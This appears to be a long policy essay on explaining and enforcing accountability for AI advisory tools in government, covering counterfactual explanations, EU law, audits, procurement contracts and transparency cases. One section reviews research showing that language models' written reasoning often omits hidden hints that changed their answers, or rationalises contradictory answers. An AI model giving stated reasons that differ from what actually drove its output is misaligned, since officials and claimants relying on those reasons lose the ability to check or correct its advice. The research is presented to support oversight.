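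The legal scholars Coglianese and Lehr argue that US administrative law does not require an intuitive link between a model's inputs and the decision. Pamuk accepts that they may be right about the law, but thinks democratic accountability requires more.

Pamuk's argument is a good reason to justify the system to the public, but individual decisions still need to be explained. A well-justified system can still record the wrong number of children for one family, and only an explanation of that family's case will reveal the error. A prediction based on how people with similar records have behaved may justify looking at a file, but it does not normally justify withdrawing a benefit, because the law normally ties that loss to facts about the claimant.

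### Four kinds of explanation

Suppose a council gives priority help with rent to tenants who score at least 12 points:

score = 2 × months of arrears + 3 × dependants

A tenant with three months of arrears and one dependant scores 2 × 3 + 3 × 1 = 9 and does not get priority.

**A readable rule** is the formula itself. The tenant can use it to recalculate the score and check whether the council used the right figures. The formula does not include the reason a dependant counts for more than a month of arrears, so the council has to justify that separately. Complex models have no rule short enough to read.

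**Factor weights** divide the result among the inputs. The obvious division here is six points for arrears and three for the dependant. SHAP, a widely used method, instead measures each input's contribution against the average case. If the average applicant has four months of arrears and two dependants, the average score is 14. Having one month less contributes −2, and having one dependant fewer contributes −3:

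9 = 14 − 2 − 3

Most of the tenant's points come from arrears, but the number of dependants accounts for most of the difference between the tenant's score and the average. Both statements are correct, so an official who reads "dependants: −3" needs to know what the −3 is measured against.

Weights become less reliable when inputs interact. *We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World* (Günther, Szabados and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a model that predicts heart disease. On a plot of similar patients, the weight for age was higher for older patients. But when the researchers raised one patient's age and left everything else unchanged, the predicted risk fell, because the weights of other inputs had changed too. A doctor reading the plot would naturally have expected the risk to rise.

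**A counterfactual** shows what would have changed the result. The tenant would have received priority with two more months of arrears (2 × 5 + 3 × 1 = 13) or one more dependant (2 × 3 + 3 × 2 = 12). One more month would not have been enough, because the score would have been only 11. *Prompt-Counterfactual Explanations for Generative AI System Behavior* (2026) adapts the method to language models by changing the prompt.

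Language models that search documents usually explain their advice by citing sources. A reviewer has to check that the source exists, that it supports the claim, and that the answer depended on it. People tend to skip the last check. If the tool recommends the same option after someone removes the cited document, the document may support the advice without having caused it.

### How a true counterfactual can mislead

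Both counterfactuals for the tenant are true, but both would be absurd as advice, because no council wants a tenant to fall further behind with the rent or have a child to gain priority. Such statements are mainly useful for finding errors. If the tenant has two children but the council recorded only one, the tenant can see from "one more dependant would have given you priority" that they should send proof of the second child.

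A counterfactual also holds only if nothing else changes. Suppose the tenant's only dependant turns 18 next month and no longer counts. Two months from now, the tenant has five months of arrears and no dependants, and scores 10. The original statement was correct when it was given, but anyone who relied on it would be worse off and still without priority.

Günther and colleagues describe the same mistake in a loan application. A bank tells a 32-year-old with $4,000 in her account that she would qualify with $14,000. She plans to save $5,000 a year, but she will be 34 when she reapplies, and the model may treat that age differently. It may even reject someone with more than $14,000, because a counterfactual doesn't guarantee that a higher balance would also qualify. She can't tell from the bank's letter whether its model behaves in either of these ways.

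One proposal is for the provider to add an "explanation card" stating the conditions under which the counterfactual holds. In an example built on German credit data, savings of 100 marks would secure the loan as long as the applicant does not open a checking account, and a change of job may alter the result. The council's card could state that the result holds only while the tenant's dependant is under 18. With such cards, the provider, who can examine the model, interprets the counterfactual so that the recipient doesn't have to.

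A card would still not show what the council could have changed. The tenant would also have received priority if the council had set the threshold at 9. Counterfactuals usually vary facts about the applicant, which makes the result look like the applicant's responsibility. A public body should therefore also state who set the threshold and why, for example that the council can afford to help 200 households a year.

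### Whether a language model's stated reasons are the real ones

Many language models now write out their reasoning before they answer, and an official may take this text for a record of how the model reached its conclusion. Researchers test whether the text is accurate by secretly influencing the model's answer and checking if the written reasoning mentions the influence.

In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Chen and colleagues at Anthropic asked models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint. One hint said that a professor favoured a certain answer, while another hid the answer in data accompanying the question. When a hint changed the model's answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint 25% of the time and DeepSeek R1 39% of the time. The rate was below 20% for many types of hint, and *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) cites this lower figure.

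An official could give such a hint by accident. If the documents for Route 14 include an email saying that the head of transport prefers renewal, the tool may recommend renewal and write two pages about costs without mentioning the email.

*Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) tested models without hints, using pairs of opposing questions. For example, it asked whether one thing is larger than another and, separately, whether the second is larger than the first. Some models answered yes to both, with a plausible argument each time. The rate of such contradictions was 13% for GPT-4o mini and 0.04% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet when it reasoned at length. The low rate for Claude is encouraging, but the test detects only unfaithful reasoning that leads to a contradiction. The same version of Claude did not disclose most of the hints in Chen's experiment.

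Models that reason at length tend to reveal more of what influenced them than models that don't, according to the research review in *Lie to Me* (2026). The percentages above are all for models from 2025 or earlier and may not apply to current ones.

Researchers also tamper with the reasoning itself. *Does Inference Scaling Improve Reasoning Faithfulness?* (2026) describes tests in which the researcher makes the model answer before it reasons, rewords the reasoning, or replaces it with meaningless filler. If the answer stays the same without the reasoning, the model probably did not need it. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* inserted errors into the reasoning to see whether the model carried them through to its answer, and found that the effect depended on the task's difficulty.

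*Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) reviews research indicating that a model's reasoning tends to be more faithful when the model needs it to solve the problem. On easier questions, a model may settle on an answer early and keep writing as if it were still deciding. Chen and colleagues' results seem to conflict with this, because the models disclosed using hints less often on harder questions, possibly because a hint lets a model skip the hard part. Officials should therefore be most careful when the documents already contain somebody's preferred conclusion.

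#### Reading the model's internal activity

Since a model's written reasoning may be unreliable, researchers also try to read what happens inside the model. One method is to train a small classifier, called a probe, to recognise patterns in the model's internal activity. *Knowledge Knows, Verbalization Tells* (2026) cites work in which probes predicted whether a model had used a hint as accurately as another AI model that read the full written reasoning. Probes applied after the model had finished reasoning were more accurate than the AI reader.

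Other methods translate the model's internal activity into words. Wang, He and colleagues do this for each fragment of text the model writes, then train a classifier to detect where the reasoning becomes unfaithful (*Verbalising Model's Computation for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness Detection*, 2026).

These methods are promising, but authorities can't yet use them to certify an official decision. In 2025 Anthropic's interpretability team still wrote of modern language models, on its research page *Transformer Circuits Thread*, that "nobody really knows how they work internally". Most authorities also have no access to the internal activity of the commercial models they use.

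#### What an authority may rely on

An authority can use a model's stated reasoning to decide what to investigate. A mention of a claimant's nationality is good cause to investigate, but the lack of one doesn't show that nationality played no part. The authority can also use the reasoning as a draft argument, provided that an official checks each fact and adopts the argument as their own.

An agency should not tell a claimant or a court that an AI tool's written explanation is the reason for the tool's output unless a test has shown that changing the supposed reason changes the output.

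### Whether explanations help people catch wrong advice

Even a faithful explanation can make a reader too trusting. In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (2021), Bansal and colleagues had people judge product reviews and answer law-school admission questions with help from an AI system about as accurate as they were. Explanations made people more likely to accept the system's answer, whether it was right or wrong, and did not make their final answers more accurate than showing only the system's confidence did.

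People can still miss a model's mistakes when the model is simple. In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (2021), Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues ran experiments in which 3,800 people estimated apartment prices with a model's help. Participants found it easier to predict the output of a transparent model with few inputs, but they were worse at noticing when it made a large mistake, apparently because the extra detail overloaded them.

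*Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos and colleagues, 2023) reports five studies in which 731 people solved mazes with an AI system that was sometimes wrong. When the maze was hard and the explanation made the answer easy to check, people followed wrong advice less often. Explanations that took as much work to check as solving the maze did not have this benefit.

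In an experiment with 308 people, Kim and colleagues similarly found that language models' explanations increased reliance on both correct and incorrect answers (*Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, 2025). People relied less on incorrect answers when the model provided sources or when its explanation contradicted itself.

These experiments did not take place in benefits offices, and most of the tasks were unlike casework. There is less evidence on professionals, but Górski reports that lawyers, who are used to facts and chains of argument, found the output of standard technical methods alien. They did not know how to interpret passages that the software had highlighted as relevant.

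The results support using explanations that are quick to verify. A benefits tool should put the relevant line of the payslip beside the sentence "earnings rose in March", so that the official can compare them in seconds. Three paragraphs of fluent reasoning would probably make the official more confident without making errors easier to find.

### What EU law requires

Article 86 of the AI Act gives people a right to "clear and meaningful explanations" of the role an AI system played in a decision and of the main elements of that decision (European Commission, *Article 86*). The right applies when a deployer bases a decision on output from a listed high-risk system, except one used in critical infrastructure. The decision must have a legal or similarly significant effect that the person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. It need not be fully automated, so the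 right still applies when an official is involved.

It is unclear whether the right in Article 86 already binds authorities. The amended timetable, which Eduverse reproduces, postpones the first three sections of the chapter on high-risk systems. Article 86 is in a different chapter, so read literally, it has applied since 2 August 2026. But the postponed sections include the rules that define a high-risk system, so an authority could argue that no tool counts as high-risk yet. Answering requests now would be safer, since the authority should know its own reasons anyway.

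Article 86 applies only where other EU law does not already provide the right. The GDPR already provides it for automated decisions under Article 22. The leading case is the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), which began when a mobile phone company refused a customer a contract costing €10 a month because an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet had found that she could not afford it.

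She asked how the company had reached that result. It told her that it had given certain data about her equal weight, and sent her a score. According to the Vienna court that handled the case, this score suggested very good credit, which contradicted the assessment behind the refusal. The company's explanation was fluent but did not describe the real decision.

The Court of Justice held that she had a right to an explanation of the "procedure and principles actually applied" to her data. The word "actually" means that the law requires the explanation to be faithful to the process used. If the score she received differed from the one used against her, the company had to explain the difference.

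The explanation must also be intelligible, so neither a complex formula nor a description of every step is enough. The company must say which personal data it used, and the complexity of its system does not exempt it from the duty to explain. The Court suggested that a counterfactual might be enough in a case like this, if it told the customer how far different data would have changed the result. An authority that follows this suggestion should also state the conditions under which the counterfactual holds.

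Dun & Bradstreet had argued that trade secrets protected the rest, and Austrian law generally denied access to personal data when access would reveal a trade secret. The Court rejected this general exclusion. A company that claims secrecy must give the information to the supervisory authority or the court, which weighs the interests in that case and decides how much the person may see.

The person may therefore never see the full method, but someone independent can compare it with the explanation. This is a sensible compromise for public tools too, but it works only if the regulator or court has the expertise to check. It also doesn't help people whose cases fall outside Article 22. Neither this judgment nor Article 86 gives the public a right to an explanation of policy-level advice.

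### Software that checks an explanation against the law

An explanation can be faithful and still give a reason that the law does not allow. Sunny and Sivan-Sevilla (2026), in *A Neuro-Symbolic Framework for Legal Accountability in Public-Sector AI*, built software to detect this in decisions about CalFresh, California's food-assistance programme. "Neuro-symbolic" means that it combines a language model with formal logic:

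1. OpenAI's o1 model translates each legal provision into a logical rule, with a reference to its source.
2. The same model translates the agency's explanation into the same vocabulary.
3. The software adds the facts of the case.
4. A solver, a program that looks for contradictions, checks whether the rules, facts, explanation and outcome can all be true together.
5. If they can't, the solver lists the provisions involved in the conflict.

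In one case, San Diego County ended a man's benefits because his "gross income exceeds the gross income limit for a household of one". He had $728.11 a month from work and $1,950.30 in unemployment benefits, a total of $2,678.41. This was above the software's limit of $2,082, so the solver found no contradiction. When the researchers changed the outcome to "eligible" but kept the explanation, the solver reported a conflict and named the income rule.

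The test used 50 cases from appeal hearings, ten each on income, residency, citizenship, resources and student status. Each case appeared once with the real outcome and once with the opposite one. The software judged 97.7% of them correctly. It was less reliable at naming the right provision, with scores ranging from 0.51 for income to 0.83 for citizenship, where 1 means it missed no provisions and named none wrongly.

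This test is easier than real work. Explaining an approval with "income too high" is an obvious contradiction, and few agencies make that mistake. Each test case also depended on a single provision, whereas real decisions often involve several provisions and some discretion. If the language model translates a provision wrongly, the solver will consistently apply the wrong rule.

The explanation in the San Diego notice passed the check even though it did not say which income the county had counted. The man said someone had told him that his unemployment benefits would not count as income, and the explanation did not address that point. The software can help catch legally impossible reasons before a letter goes out, but a pass does not mean that the claimant can understand or check the letter.

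### A standard for each stated reason

An authority can combine these findings into a standard that applies three tests to each reason it gives for relying on a tool's output. The reason must refer to an input in the stored record, changing that input must change the output, and the law must allow the reason. The table applies these tests to four reasons for denying the tenant priority.

| Stated reason | In the record? | Does changing it change the result? | Does the law allow it? |
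|---|---|---|---|
| "You have one dependant" | Yes, on the application form | Yes, with two the score is 12 | Yes, if the scheme's rules list it |
| "You have too much in savings" | Yes, on the bank statement | No, the formula ignores savings | Perhaps, but it is not the real reason |
| "Your district has high arrears" | No, the tool received no district | Not testable | Not if the rules concern each household's own need |
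| "You did not cooperate" | No | Not testable | Only if the rules say so and someone recorded the facts |

The second test needs care when two reasons are each sufficient for the advice. Suppose a tool advises refusing a claim because the income is too high and proof of residence is missing. Lowering the income alone won't change the advice, because the missing proof is still a reason to refuse. The tester should first add the proof of residence and then vary the income.

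Tests of a language model need repeated runs because its answers can vary even when the input doesn't. Suppose the Route 14 tool's stated reason for ranking renewal first is that the operator can't staff an on-request bus before 2028. The tester changes the year in the operator's letter to 2026 and runs each version 50 times. If renewal comes first in 45 runs with the original letter and 44 with the altered one, staffing was probably not the reason. If it comes first in 45 runs with the original and 12 with the altered one, the stated reason clearly matters, although others may too.

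The tests apply to the tool's output. Nobody can rerun an official's reasoning, so any reason the official adds must cite evidence in the file and have a legal basis. The letter should state which reasons came from the tool and which from the official.

#### Cost

For a formula or a statistical model, software can run the second test on every case almost instantly. Language models need more computing, because testing three reasons with 50 runs each, plus 50 runs of the original, takes 200 runs per decision. An office could test a random sample and every case that someone appeals. The legal work of listing which reasons the rules allow takes more effort than running the tests, but an office that can't produce such a list is not ready to automate advice on those rules.

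#### Gaming

People who know the criteria may change their behaviour to meet them. If a tenant gains priority by sending a second child's birth certificate, the scheme is working as intended. If tenants stop paying rent to gain points, the council should change the rule that rewards arrears instead of hiding it.

The case for secrecy is stronger for fraud indicators, because someone who knows that round sums trigger a check can claim £401 instead of £400. The authority can withhold these indicators from the public but show them to a regulator or court, as the Court of Justice requires for trade secrets. It can still give full reasons for the final decision, because a finding of fraud has to rest on what the investigation found, not on the indicator that prompted it.

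#### Loss of accuracy

An office choosing between a simple model and a complex one should compare their performance on its own task. The economist Diane Coyle argues in Brookings' *The tensions between explainable AI and good public policy* that larger and more complex models usually perform better and are harder to understand. This is true of many tasks, but in *The accuracy, fairness, and limits of predicting recidivism* (2018), Dressel and Farid found that a simple model using only age and previous convictions predicted reoffending about as well as COMPAS, a commercial tool used in US courts. If a complex model predicts much better, the office can use it to decide which files to examine first, and base its decisions on what officials find in those files.

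Coyle's other objection is harder to answer. An algorithm needs an exact aim, but policies are often compromises between people who want different things, and they work partly because nobody spells out the aim. When the pandemic stopped exams in Britain in 2020, an algorithm adjusted the grades that teachers had predicted. It gave most weight to each school's results in earlier years, so strong pupils at weak schools lost out. It did not adjust grades for small classes, which are common at private schools. The government wanted to prevent grade inflation but had not said so publicly beforehand. Coyle concludes that explaining the model better can't resolve such a conflict between aims.

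A checkable explanation could have exposed the conflict earlier. "Pupils at your school did badly in earlier years" cites a recorded input, and changing that input changes the grade. The explanation is accurate, but a school's past results are not an acceptable basis for deciding an individual pupil's grade. Ministers could have asked whether they were before sending out the results.

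## Enforcing the requirements through contracts, audits, courts and publication

An authority can adopt a good standard for explanations and then ignore it. Enforcement requires someone outside the team that runs the tool who can demand the records and impose consequences if they are missing. Contracts, audits, courts and publication give that power to different people.

| Instrument | Who can use it | What triggers it | What it can compel |
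|---|---|---|---|
| Contract | The authority that buys the tool | A purchase, and later a breach | Whatever the supplier agreed to |
| Audit | An audit office, a regulator or an auditor the authority hires | A schedule, a complaint or the auditor's own choice | Records and interviews, sometimes the code |
| Court case or information request | People the decision affects; for information requests, usually anyone | A decision, or a refusal to disclose | Disclosure; in court, also the annulment of a decision |
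| Publication | Any reader | The launch of a tool, or a yearly deadline | A description that the authority writes itself |

### Contract terms

A public body has the most influence over a supplier before it signs. For a tool like the one in the Route 14 example, it should ask for at least four terms (the periods are only illustrations):

- Access to logs: the county can copy every request and reply, keep the copies after the contract ends, and show them to auditors, courts and the people affected.
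- Notice of new versions: the supplier announces changes to the model, its hidden instructions or its filters 30 days ahead, and keeps the old version running for 90 days so that the county can compare the two.
- Testing: the county and its auditors may test the tool without asking and may publish the results, which some software licences forbid.
- Exit: the supplier hands over the records in an open format, and the county can leave without penalty if a new version fails its tests.

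A bus passenger normally can't enforce the contract, because only the county and the supplier are parties to it. The county may also fail to notice a breach. Deloitte repaid part of its fee to the Australian government only after an outside researcher found the invented sources.

US federal agencies may struggle to get such terms at all. *FAR from the APA* (2026), an essay by James Goodwin and Arvind Salem on the *Yale Journal on Regulation*'s Notice & Comment blog, blames the Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR), the main rulebook for federal purchasing. Part 12 of the FAR, which covers commercial products, goes back to a 1994 law meant to let the government buy as quickly as a business does. Agencies must find out whether a suitable commercial product exists and, if so, buy it, generally on the same terms as other customers. They can ask for more, but the supplier can refuse.

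Goodwin and Salem conclude that agencies buying under Part 12 of the FAR can't force a supplier to disclose its training data, its audit logs or the model's weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour). They see a conflict with the Administrative Procedure Act, which bars agencies from relying on factors that Congress did not intend them to consider. An agency that doesn't know what a model learned from can't rule out that its advice reflects such a factor. They want agencies to buy AI for these decisions under Part 15 instead, which lets agencies negotiate each term but takes longer.

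The argument is strongest for version notices, hidden instructions and filters, which an agency can't reconstruct by itself. It is weaker for logs, because an agency can store its own requests and replies. It is also weaker for training data, because a list of the websites a model learned from would not show whether any of them influenced a particular rule, but a test that changes one detail of the request might.

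The government has tried to set contract terms centrally. Memoranda from the Office of Management and Budget bind agencies but not their suppliers. In March 2026 the General Services Administration (GSA), the main purchasing agency for civilian departments, proposed a clause that would bind suppliers directly. It would have required open data formats, so that agencies could switch suppliers, and incident reports within one to 72 hours, according to *GSA Delays Rollout of AI Procurement Terms and Conditions*, by the law firm Wiley. It would also have required "unbiased" AI, as the administration's executive orders define it. A critique in Lawfare described "too many competing agendas forced into a single instrument", and technology companies objected that the clause threatened their intellectual property. In June the GSA asked for comments on a clause about safeguarding data in large language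 models, and the Association for Competitive Technology (2026) replied in August.

European buyers can use voluntary model contract clauses for AI, which a group of public buyers supported by the European Commission published and then updated in March 2025. The clauses grew out of terms that Amsterdam wrote in 2018. The full version, for high-risk tools, requires the supplier to keep documentation and logs, accept audits and help the authority explain individual decisions. A lighter version covers other tools. Buyers attach the clauses to an ordinary contract that settles matters such as price and liability. The clauses closely follow the AI Act's duties, so a buyer who wants to see the options a tool discarded should add a term for that. There is little evidence on how the clauses work in practice.

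### How many decisions an auditor must check

Auditors differ in what they can see. A national audit office usually has a legal right to a government body's records. Under the EU's AI Act, the authorities that supervise high-risk tools can demand the provider's documentation, and the source code if documents and tests are insufficient. An auditor hired by the government body sees only what that body and its supplier agree to show. Someone who can only send requests to the tool can test it for bias, but needs the stored records to learn what advice it gave officials last year.

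With access to the records, an auditor can learn a lot from a small sample. Suppose 5% of an office's decisions lack a complete audit trail. Each decision the auditor picks at random then has a 95% chance of being complete. The chance that 59 in a row are all complete is 0.95⁵⁹, or 4.8%, so a sample of 59 has about a 95% chance of including at least one incomplete trail. The general formula is

*n* = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − *p*), rounded up

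where *p* is the share of incomplete trails. For a share of 10% the auditor needs 29 decisions, and for 1% the auditor needs 299. The size of the office hardly matters as long as it makes far more decisions than the auditor checks.

Such a sample can reveal a problem but gives only a rough idea of its size. If three of the 59 trails are incomplete, the true share could be anywhere from about 1% to 14%. The sample can also miss a small branch entirely. If a branch takes 2% of the decisions, there is a 30% chance that none of its files are in the sample.

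The auditor should draw the sample from the list of payments or letters sent rather than from the log, which would omit any decision that nobody recorded. The auditor must also be able to recognise an incomplete trail. An auditor who overlooks half of them has only a 78% chance of finding one in the sample of 59.

### New York City's bias audits

New York City's Local Law 144 is a well-documented test of a legal duty to audit. It covers hiring and promotion, not advice on public decisions, but a duty to audit government advisory tools would face similar difficulties. Employers who use certain automated tools must have an independent auditor check each year whether the tools select people of different sexes, races and ethnicities at different rates. They must also publish a summary of the audit and notify candidates. The city can fine them up to $1,500 per violation per day.

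The duty applies only if the tool "substantially" assists or replaces human judgement. Under the city's rules, this means the employer relies on the tool's output alone, gives it more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule a human conclusion. An employer can avoid the audit by deciding that the score is one factor among several. In *Null Compliance* (2024), Wright and colleagues checked the websites of 391 employers and found 18 published audits. They could not tell how many of the others were breaking the law, because employers outside its scope do not have to publish an audit.

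New York State's comptroller then examined how the city had enforced the law from July 2023 to June 2025. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) summarises the results. The city relied on complaints, but 75% of the auditors' test calls to its hotline never reached the responsible department. The department had reviewed the published audits of 32 companies and found one problem, while the comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential problems at the same companies. The department did not use its formal workbook for such reviews or consult the city's technology office, although both were available to it.

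If an auditor of advisory tools caught only one problem in 17, the sample of 59 decisions would have about a 16% chance of revealing an incomplete trail, instead of 95%. The comparison is rough because the 17 were potential violations and the department might dispute some of them. It still suggests that training reviewers better could uncover more problems than enlarging the sample.

Timko and Schmidt report in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that one test caller was told to complain to the employer that had supposedly broken the law. The department accepted ten of the comptroller's 13 recommendations in full and one in part. It refused to set up a process for finding violations without a complaint, citing limited resources, and refused to research why it received so few complaints. Complaints are probably few partly because rejected candidates rarely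 know that a tool played a part. People whose objections are missing from a summary of public comments rarely know this either.

### Requests for prompts and other records

People can also ask an authority directly. Ascher, in *Seeking Disclosure of AI Usage in Agency Rulemaking*, suggests doing so during the public consultation on a proposed US rule. The organisation Governing for Impact put eleven questions to the Office of Personnel Management about a rule on the status of civil servants. They ask

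- whether the agency used AI in the rulemaking, and how
- which product it used and how it selected it
- how it bought the product
- whether anyone had adapted the model for a particular purpose
- what kinds of data the model learned from
- what prompts staff entered
- what the model returned
- how staff used the output
- how they checked it
- how they protected data and privacy
- what part people outside the agency played.

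The legal basis is the agency's duty to disclose the critical facts behind a proposal, including its assumptions and data. Ascher concedes that this duty may not cover every use of AI. An agency that used a chatbot only to polish its wording could argue that the rule doesn't rest on the chatbot's output. Ascher expects that agencies will at least have to give a reasoned reply to a comment that makes a legal case for disclosure.

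The US Freedom of Information Act is a weaker route, because agencies can withhold internal deliberations that came before a decision. An agency could argue that a prompt falls under this exemption because it resembles a note to a colleague. Plaintiffs in the humanities-grants case obtained a full account only by suing.

A poor record can also hurt the agency that kept it. Another essay on Notice & Comment considers officials who use AI to choose between bidders for a government contract. Under time pressure, they can let the AI replace their judgement rather than support it, which leaves the file with conclusions but no analysis of the trade-offs. If a losing bidder challenges the award in court, the agency must show how the facts led to its choice.

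Requests for ministers' chatbot records have had mixed results. In March 2025, *New Scientist* used the UK's freedom-of-information law to obtain ChatGPT conversations of Peter Kyle, then technology secretary. He had asked why small businesses were slow to adopt AI and which podcasts he should appear on. A similar request in Germany failed because the digital minister denied any official use of chatbots. Other ministers can use the same defence unless the law bases disclosure on what the conversation was about.

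The need for candid deliberation is a reason to delay releasing such records, but a weak reason to withhold them permanently, because a conversation becomes less sensitive once the decision has been made.

### The BOSCO source code

Spain's highest court has examined in unusual detail the arguments for keeping code secret. The case concerned BOSCO, a program that decides whether a household qualifies for a discount on its electricity bill. An electricity company enters the household's details, and the program returns a green or red flag, which the company must follow. A household that fails the check doesn't learn which condition it failed.

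Civio, a Spanish transparency group, requested BOSCO's code and related documents in 2018. Spain's transparency council granted access to the technical specification and test results but not the code. In 2019 Civio revealed errors that had denied eligible people the discount, as Civio's *Towards transparency of automated decisions* recounts. In court, the group cited widows whom BOSCO had wrongly refused. Two lower courts still sided with the government.

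The government argued that an attacker who could read the code might find an unknown flaw and use it to break into tax and social-security databases without the ministry noticing. The attacker could then learn who was disabled or had suffered gender-based violence. The government also claimed copyright in the program.

In September 2025 Spain's Supreme Court ordered the government to hand over the code (Tribunal Supremo, *Sentencia núm. 1.119/2025*, 2025). The court accepted that disclosure increases the risk of an attack. But the government's own expert had reported that this was true of any program, so refusing disclosure on that ground would keep all public code secret. Spanish law instead requires courts to weigh the interests in each case. The judges added that outside scrutiny can reveal flaws early, and that Spain had published the code of its Covid-19 contact-tracing app.

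The court gave the copyright claim little weight because copyright mainly protects investments in a competitive market, whereas the state had created BOSCO for a public task. It suggested that the government could limit misuse by making the recipient sign a confidentiality agreement. Only the code would show whether the program followed the law, so a description of how it was supposed to work was not enough. No independent authority was checking such programs either.

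Fear that applicants would game the system would have been a poor reason to keep this code secret, though it can justify hiding fraud indicators. The law already states who qualifies for the discount, so the code should contain nothing an applicant could exploit.

The ruling may help less with other advisory tools, because BOSCO applies fixed rules, belongs to the state and leaves no decision to an official. A company that owns its model has a stronger claim to secrecy than the state. If an official makes the final decision, the authority can argue that the official's reasons are what matters. A language model's source code would also reveal little, so it would be more useful to disclose the prompts, hidden instructions and test results.

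Civio won the case but was still waiting for the code at the end of 2025. The group had also counted 1,266 transparency rulings that Spanish authorities had failed to obey between 2015 and March 2025, including 324 that central government had failed to obey. Vink (2026) reports in *Hidden automated decisions for social services* that Civio is preparing new requests that rely on the judgment, some of them about the algorithms of the social-security and employment services. A right to information needs a deadline and a penalty for missing it, because otherwise an authority can lose in court and still withhold the information.

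### Public registers of tools

A register lets people find out that a tool exists before it has harmed anyone. The UK's Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard is a template in which an authority describes a tool's purpose, data and influence on decisions, and the role of human reviewers. It covers tools that significantly influence decisions affecting the public or that interact directly with the public. This wording could include some policy-level advice that the EU's high-risk list omits.

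The government made the standard mandatory for its departments in February 2024. By January 2025, the register held 33 records, according to Parliament's Public Accounts Committee, which criticised the slow progress. The duty comes from government policy rather than statute, and a department that publishes nothing faces no fine. Departments can also leave out sensitive details for reasons such as national security. Without a separate count of the tools in use, outsiders can't tell what share of them the register covers.

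Other registers have the same weakness. A state audit found that New York City relies on its agencies to report their own AI tools (City & State, 2026). The city replied that its latest annual report listed a record number, which could mean that agencies use more tools or that they report them more honestly. US federal agencies reported 3,611 uses of AI in their inventories for 2025 and classed 445 of them as high-impact, according to *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement*. Because agencies classify their own uses, one that misjudges a tool's impact will put it in the wrong group.

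Auditors can check a register against invoices, just as they can check a log. The check will miss free chatbots and tools that staff built themselves, but it doesn't depend on what the authority chooses to report. When a tool influences a decision, the authority should also put the tool's register number on the decision letter. The claimant could then look up the tool, instead of knowing only that one of 3,611 entries might apply.

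### Sanctions

| Sanction | Main strength | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Fine | Can increase with the seriousness of the breach | An authority pays it with public money |
| Suspension of the tool | Stops further harm | Leaves earlier decisions in place |
| Annulment of the decision | Gives the person affected another chance | Someone has to sue, and the authority may decide the same way again |
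| Presumption against an authority that kept no record | Removes the advantage of having no evidence | Can punish an honest technical failure |

Fines suit suppliers better than authorities. The Dutch tax authority's fine of €2.75 million equalled the minimum compensation for 92 of the tens of thousands of parents it had wrongly accused. The AI Act lets each EU country decide whether its public authorities can be fined. Even large fines do little to deter breaches that inspectors rarely find. In New York, a single violation that lasts all year could cost an employer up to $547,500, but the city found only one problem among 32 companies.

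Suspending a tool makes sense when it is likely to harm more people while a dispute continues. In 2020 a court in The Hague stopped the Dutch government from using SyRI, a system that combined data from many agencies to flag possible welfare fraud, because its secrecy and intrusiveness violated the right to private life. An office needs a manual procedure ready in case its tool is suspended, because a judge may hesitate to order a suspension that would interrupt payments.

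Annulment helps the individual most directly, but it may not undo all the harm. The humanities grantees won their case but may have to sue again for their money.

All three sanctions depend on evidence, so an authority may be safer with no record than with an embarrassing one. A presumption reverses that incentive. If the authority can't show what the tool advised, the court assumes that the official followed the tool without considering anything else, unless the authority proves otherwise. An EU directive covering products sold from 9 December 2026 has a similar rule. Courts presume that a product is defective if its maker fails to disclose evidence they have ordered it to produce. The directive covers harm such as injury and damaged property, but not an unfair benefit decision.

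The presumption should apply only to records the authority had a duty to keep, and a server failure it reported at once should be a defence. The usual result should be a new decision by a person who has not seen the old advice. Otherwise, someone with no right to a benefit could receive it because of a lost file. If the supplier deleted the logs, the authority can recover its costs under the contract.

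### Why a missing option is hardest to enforce

Auditors can see when a log is missing. Testers can disprove a false explanation by changing the supposed reason and finding that the advice stays the same, and override records can show which officials never depart from the advice. But an option that nobody thought of won't appear in any record unless someone was required to look for other options.

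An auditor could see in the Route 14 record that the tool had generated the option of a shared service with the neighbouring county and then dropped it. If the model had never suggested that option, the record would still be complete, but it would contain no sign of the omission. Ascher's eleven questions would not reveal it either. Probably nobody would sue, because the passengers who would have benefited would not know what they had missed.

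The duty therefore has to make authorities create a record. It could require an authority to draw up its reference set before it opens the tool and send a digital fingerprint of the list to the audit office. The authority could then publish the options it is considering and those it has rejected, and let people propose others for 30 days. Once a passenger group has proposed the shared service on the record, a court can ask why the county ignored it. This process would suit decisions about a budget or a rule, but it would be excessive for a memo that only helps an official prepare for a meeting.

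Even for large decisions, each new duty adds work, and the US experience shows that this can cause long delays. Nicholas Caputo notes in *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* that a recent revision of the limit on fine-particle air pollution took three years to change one number. The agency had to process 700,000 comments and published about 200 pages of reasons. Caputo calls the problem a "capability-accountability trap". Government needs experts for complex problems, but their work becomes too complex for courts, Congress and the public to oversee. The law has responded with more procedure, which makes government slower and even harder to follow.

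Caputo argues that AI could loosen this trap because it makes complicated records cheaper to understand. A court or a campaign group could have a model translate the technical material, find the assumptions on which a conclusion depends and check them against the evidence. Caputo proposes three legal changes to support this:

- A "Model and System Dossier" would become part of the official record and document each AI system's purpose, tests, monitoring and versions.
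- A "material-model-change trigger" would specify when an update changes a tool so much that it amounts to amending the rule the tool applies, which would require a new procedure.
- "Deference to audit" would have courts give more weight to an agency's decision if the agency had audited its AI to set standards.

One audit could cover thousands of decisions, so the cost of oversight would grow more slowly than the number of decisions.

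The most promising way to find missing options with a model is to have it search what people wrote. It could go through all 700,000 comments, list the alternatives proposed in them and mark those the agency never answered, which a judge's staff could not do by hand. Asking a second model to invent options would be a weaker check, because language models tend to leave out the same human ideas.

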